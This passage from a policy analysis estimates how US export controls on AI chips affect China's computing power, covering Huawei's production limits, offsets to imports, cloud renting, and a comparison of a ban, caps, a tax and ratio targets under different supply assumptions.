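The last column splits Epoch AI's total by counting each Ascend 950 as about half an H100, as Epoch AI does. Only 14 percent of Huawei's computing power this year comes from chips with Chinese HBM. Nearly two fifths comes from 910Cs, many of them built with memory that Chinese companies bought before the United States restricted HBM sales in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year.

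Chinese HBM production is growing quickly from a tiny base. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 100,000 by 2028. Even so, Epoch AI thinks Huawei would produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM.

Chinese chip supply is probably very inelastic over periods of up to a year. Smuggled B300 servers cost several times the American price in November, so Chinese chipmakers already had a strong incentive to produce more. Huawei could put slower memory on more chips, as it has with the 950PR, but those chips are less useful for generating a model's answers, which depends heavily on memory speed.

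### How much Chinese output could offset imports

In any given year, a restriction can't have added more to Chinese production than everything Chinese chipmakers made that year, because their output could not have been less than zero if imports had been legal.

In IFP's baseline scenario, China imports 1.95 million B300-equivalents. Even if those imports eliminated all 167,000 that IFP expected Chinese companies to make, the lost production would offset only 8.6 percent of the imports, and China would still gain nearly 1.8 million. If the lost production were 290,000 instead, it would offset 15 percent.

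Chinese chips compare better on memory bandwidth. Huawei's 2026 output has about as much in total as 480,000 B300s, so losing all of it would offset about a quarter of the bandwidth from the baseline imports. China would still have far more bandwidth than under a ban.

The limit is much less informative for smaller sales. One million H200s are about 263,000 B300-equivalents. IFP estimates Chinese production at 167,000 B300-equivalents, so losing all of it would offset 63 percent of the imports. Epoch AI's estimate of Chinese production is larger than the imports, so with that figure the calculation can't rule out a full offset.

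Actual losses would probably be much smaller than any of these maximums. As long as the Chinese price covers its costs, Huawei has no reason to leave scarce memory unused just because some customers also have H200s. A million H200s would probably lower Chinese prices without reducing Huawei's output much.

Unlimited Blackwell sales would hurt Huawei more. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000, and the B300 is 6.75 times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic. Huawei would have to cut its price to about $5,900 to match the B300's 4-bit speed per dollar. But the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, so Huawei would probably lose customers who train models before those who mainly answer users' queries. Beijing could also protect Huawei by limiting imports, as it did with the H200.

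### Will restrictions make China produce more later?

Opponents of the chip controls worry mostly about their longer-term effects. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that a shortage of American chips gives Huawei a larger market and China a stronger reason to invest in its own industry. On this view, selling China capable but not leading chips would weaken that incentive. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* makes a similar case, citing Huawei's move from TSMC to factories in mainland China and a 344 billion yuan state semiconductor fund created in 2024, about as large as the 2014 and 2019 funds combined.

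In economic terms, the claim is that Chinese supply is much more elastic over a decade than over a year. This is very plausible, because new factories take years to build and a memory maker that expects a protected market has good reason to build them.

However, ITIF's main evidence that China was closing the gap, Huawei's 910C, is weaker than it looks. Epoch AI cites a teardown of one 910C that found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had used a front company to buy TSMC wafers, so the chip depended a good deal on evading the controls. ITIF also reported that analysts expected the 910C to match the H100, but McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that it performed about 60 percent as well.

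The limit based on total Chinese output leaves more room for the objection over time. Suppose China would buy 26 percent of Nvidia's output without controls, the same as China's share of Nvidia's revenue before 2022. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, so China would buy about 26 million. Huawei would make only about one million with Chinese HBM, enough to replace about 4 percent of those purchases.

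For 2030, Epoch AI considers an optimistic case in which China processes two million memory wafers a month and uses 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, enough to replace 46 to 69 percent of China's purchases if Nvidia's output had not grown since 2028. The objection would then be strong, but only if most of this Chinese industry would not exist without the chip controls.

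China would probably have made much of its investment in domestic chipmaking even without the controls. Beijing set up two of its big semiconductor funds before the United States first restricted AI chips in 2022, and ITIF says China wants to make 70 percent of its own semiconductors by the end of the decade. Phillips-Robins notes that China's drive for self-sufficiency long predates the chip controls. The larger 2024 fund may be partly a response to them, but it covers the whole semiconductor industry and doesn't show how many extra AI chips will result.

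A second reply is that American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment limit what the extra investment can buy. SMIC can't get the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on a wafer. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at roughly 5-nanometre transistor density, about half that of TSMC's leading process, until at least the end of the decade. McGuire calculated that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia.

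ITIF agrees with much of this. It supports the equipment controls and calls them far more effective than broad restrictions on chips, because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." But equipment controls also strengthen chip controls by making Chinese supply less elastic, so Chinese companies can replace fewer of the chips that Washington blocks. A government would need to keep equipment controls tight to rely on chip controls for ten years.

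The restrictions have gaps. Only some Chinese companies are barred from buying an older but still important kind of lithography machine, and Phillips-Robins recommends banning all sales of it. China can also import most of the tools for stacking chips on top of one another. Huawei hopes stacking will make up for SMIC's less advanced process, but Epoch AI doesn't expect a stacked Ascend chip before 2030.

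The Brookings proposal depends on Beijing's cooperation, because American sales can weaken Chinese investment only if Beijing allows them. In 2026 Beijing held back hundreds of thousands of H200s that Chinese companies wanted, so Chinese chipmakers kept the protected market that the sales were supposed to take away. McGuire thought Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. But a year later Beijing was holding up far better chips in Hong Kong, and its motive seems to be at least partly to protect domestic chipmakers.

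Long's ITIF model estimates that American companies would lose $77 billion in sales if they left China entirely, of which Chinese companies would gain only $9 billion. This is weak support for either side, because the model assumes that foreign companies replace every lost dollar in proportion to their market shares. Most of the gains go to companies in South Korea, Europe, Taiwan and Japan. But American controls also cover many AI chips made abroad with American technology, so most of those companies couldn't legally replace the lost sales.

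### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that can't buy a B300 may still be able to use one over the internet. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a Shanghai start-up that trained models on about 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia. Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for 15,000 B200s. Together these chips amount to only about 12,000 B300-equivalents, so the size of the whole market matters more than these two examples.

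Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much American computing power Chinese companies rent. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that they could in principle rent about nine million H100-equivalents. She starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents of American-designed chips sold from 2022 to 2025, then subtracts those owned by companies that don't rent them out, those sold to China and those used by American frontier labs. Her lower bound, based on reported deals, is 670,000, which she thinks is closer to the actual amount. She also cites ChinaTalk's estimate of about one million.

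The latest figures are higher. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a Center for Technology and Statecraft estimate that 13 percent of the American computing power China uses remotely is in the United States. ByteDance accounts for most of that 13 percent, renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwells by the end of 2026. If both figures are right, Chinese companies rent at least 460,000 Blackwell-equivalents worldwide. But the estimate for ByteDance ranges from 10,000 to 200,000, so the minimum for the whole market could be anywhere from 77,000 to 1.5 million.

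The next table compares Chinese companies' sources of computing power. The rows cover different periods, so they don't add up to a total for 2026.

| Source | Period | B300-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese production | 2026 | about 290,000 |
| Smuggled chips (Epoch AI's median) | 2025 | about 126,000 |
| Licensed Hopper chips | Nvidia's latest quarter | about 23,000 |
| Rented chips (King's lower bound) | All in use | about 176,000 |
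| Rented chips (implied by the Center's figures) | All in use, end of 2026 | at least 460,000 |

ChinaTalk checked its estimate of China's total computing power by estimating how much Chinese AI models need. Both methods gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but the agreement depends heavily on an assumed usage rate. The second method found a minimum need of 558,000 H100-equivalents and multiplied it by five, assuming that Chinese companies use only 20 percent of their capacity at any time. If they used 40 percent, the result would be 1.4 million.

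When few chips are sold to China, renting affects the compute advantage more than supply elasticity does. In IFP's scenario with a ban and 4 percent smuggling, the advantage is 11.7x if supply is elastic and 11.2x if it isn't. If Chinese companies also rented 176,000 B300-equivalents of new American-owned capacity, the advantage measured by who uses the chips would be about 8x.

Nearly all this renting was legal until November, but large deals abroad now need a licence under the new remote access rule. If the Indonesian chips were B200s, they would be about eight times the rule's threshold, and Tencent's Japanese chips are fifty times the threshold. The rule therefore covers deals large enough to matter, though the Bureau of Industry and Security could license them.

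It doesn't cover data centres in the United States. Tan explains that the Bureau has few tools for these, because a sale from one company in America to another is not an export, even if the buyer has a foreign parent. The Remote Access Security Act would change this by treating remote use as an export. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reports that the bill has passed the House, but it isn't law.

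Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in America instead. They have been reluctant to do so, probably because American intelligence agencies can watch them more easily there. Rogelberg reports that SemiAnalysis, in a study published after the November rule, still expects large Chinese cloud companies to double their overseas leasing between 2026 and 2029.

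When the rule does end a lease, other customers can use the chips almost immediately. The chips already exist, so TSMC's speed of expansion doesn't matter. The B300s offered for resale in November and the falling rents in Asia suggest that this shift to other customers has begun. Over several years, the elasticity of chip supply does matter, because cloud companies that lose Chinese customers may order fewer chips.

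### How the end of renting can look like inelastic supply

Elastic supply can also look inelastic when Washington allows sales, because American cloud companies order fewer chips if their Chinese customers buy their own. Suppose the cloud companies plan to buy 1,000 chips and rent 100 of them to Chinese companies, which also get 50 chips from Huawei. If Washington then lets the Chinese companies buy American chips, they buy 100 and stop renting, and the cloud companies order only 900. Total orders stay at 1,000, as they would if supply were fixed, even though chipmakers could have made more.

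Chipmakers produce 1,000 chips for the two groups in both cases, even if their factories could have made twice as many. Chinese companies use 150 chips in both cases, and everyone else uses 900. But American companies own 100 fewer chips than planned and Chinese companies own 100 more, so an analyst who counts chips by owner would find a displacement rate of 1 and see the American advantage fall from 20:1 to 6:1.

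This possibility, which IFP's inelastic scenarios include, is less likely during a shortage, when a cloud company can rent the 100 chips to another customer and has no reason to reduce its order. The Chinese purchases then increase total output if chipmakers can expand production, and otherwise leave fewer chips for other buyers.

Ownership still matters for policy, because the United States can restrict a lease but can't take back chips that are already in China. Tan notes that renting therefore gives the United States leverage it can use only once. He also lists drawbacks to using it, including Chinese retaliation and a heavy burden on cloud companies to check who their customers are. Jensen Huang, however, said at a Senate hearing in December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them.

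### Four policies under both supply assumptions

A government that doesn't know the supply elasticity can still choose a policy that works reasonably well whether supply is elastic or inelastic. The next table compares four policies, using IFP's October figures and leaving out smuggling and renting. The estimates for the tax assume that China would want the baseline 1.95 million B300-equivalents at today's price and that all buyers have a demand elasticity of 1.

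| Policy | B300-equivalents sold to China | Advantage if supply is elastic | Advantage if output is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 31x | 31x |
| Cap of one million H200s | 263,000 | 12.0x | 11.6x |
| Cap meant to give a 10x advantage, set assuming elastic supply | 350,000 | 10.0x | 9.5x |
| 25 percent tax on sales revenue | 1.46 million (elastic) or 1.21 million (fixed) | 3.2x | 3.1x |

If officials can enforce it, a ban has the same effect on Chinese computing power whether chip supply is elastic or inelastic. Elasticity determines only how much American buyers gain. A ban's main risks depend on how China responds over the next decade, and a better estimate of TSMC's supply elasticity would do little to clarify them.

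A fixed cap is nearly as safe, because China can't buy more than the permitted number, however TSMC responds and however much Beijing subsidises the buyers. A mistake about elasticity changes the advantage by only a few percent. If each H200 sold to China deprives other buyers of 1.9 times the computing power it provides, as IFP's memory calculation implies, the advantage with fixed output is 11.1x. The January 2026 rule isn't quite this kind of cap, because it sets the limit as a share of past American sales.

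A tax is a poor way to control how many chips China gets because its effect on quantity is hard to predict. In this example, a 25 percent tax cuts Chinese purchases by 25 percent if supply is elastic and by 21 percent if output is fixed. The advantage over China is nearly the same in both cases because a shortage reduces everyone's purchases. But the advantage would fall to 2.5x if subsidised Chinese companies bought 1.46 million B300-equivalents despite the shortage. If Nvidia instead kept its price the same for everyone and served the most profitable customers first, it might sell China nothing.

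Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, propose limiting sales so that the United States keeps a chosen advantage over China in total installed computing power. They suggest a ratio of eight or nine to one, compared with between nine and twelve to one in April 2026. Representative Moolenaar has proposed stopping sales whenever the ratio falls below ten to one.

When the target is high, a mistake about elasticity has little effect on such a cap. Officials who wanted a 10x advantage in new computing power would allow 350,000 B300-equivalents if supply were elastic and 325,000 if output were fixed. With a 2x target, officials who assumed elastic supply would allow 2.4 million, but the actual advantage would be only 1.3x if output turned out to be fixed.

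Errors about China's own computing power are more serious. If Chinese companies make 290,000 B300-equivalents instead of 167,000, the 10x target leaves room to import only 227,000. IFP assumes smugglers bring in 276,000, which would leave no room for legal sales. Phillips-Robins and Tan acknowledge this difficulty and note that estimates of Huawei's 2025 output ranged from 200,000 to 800,000 chips. They suggest that officials decide which mistake would be worse and set the ratio accordingly.

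They also want exported chips to match the best chips China can make in quantity. This policy is less safe if output is fixed. By their figures, the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's 910C. An H200 slowed to the 910C's level would presumably use the same memory as an ordinary H200. If memory were the bottleneck, other buyers would lose about 2.5 units of computing power for each unit China gained, up from 1.9 with an ordinary H200. A limit on total computing power avoids this problem, because Nvidia could supply the permitted amount with fewer, better chips.
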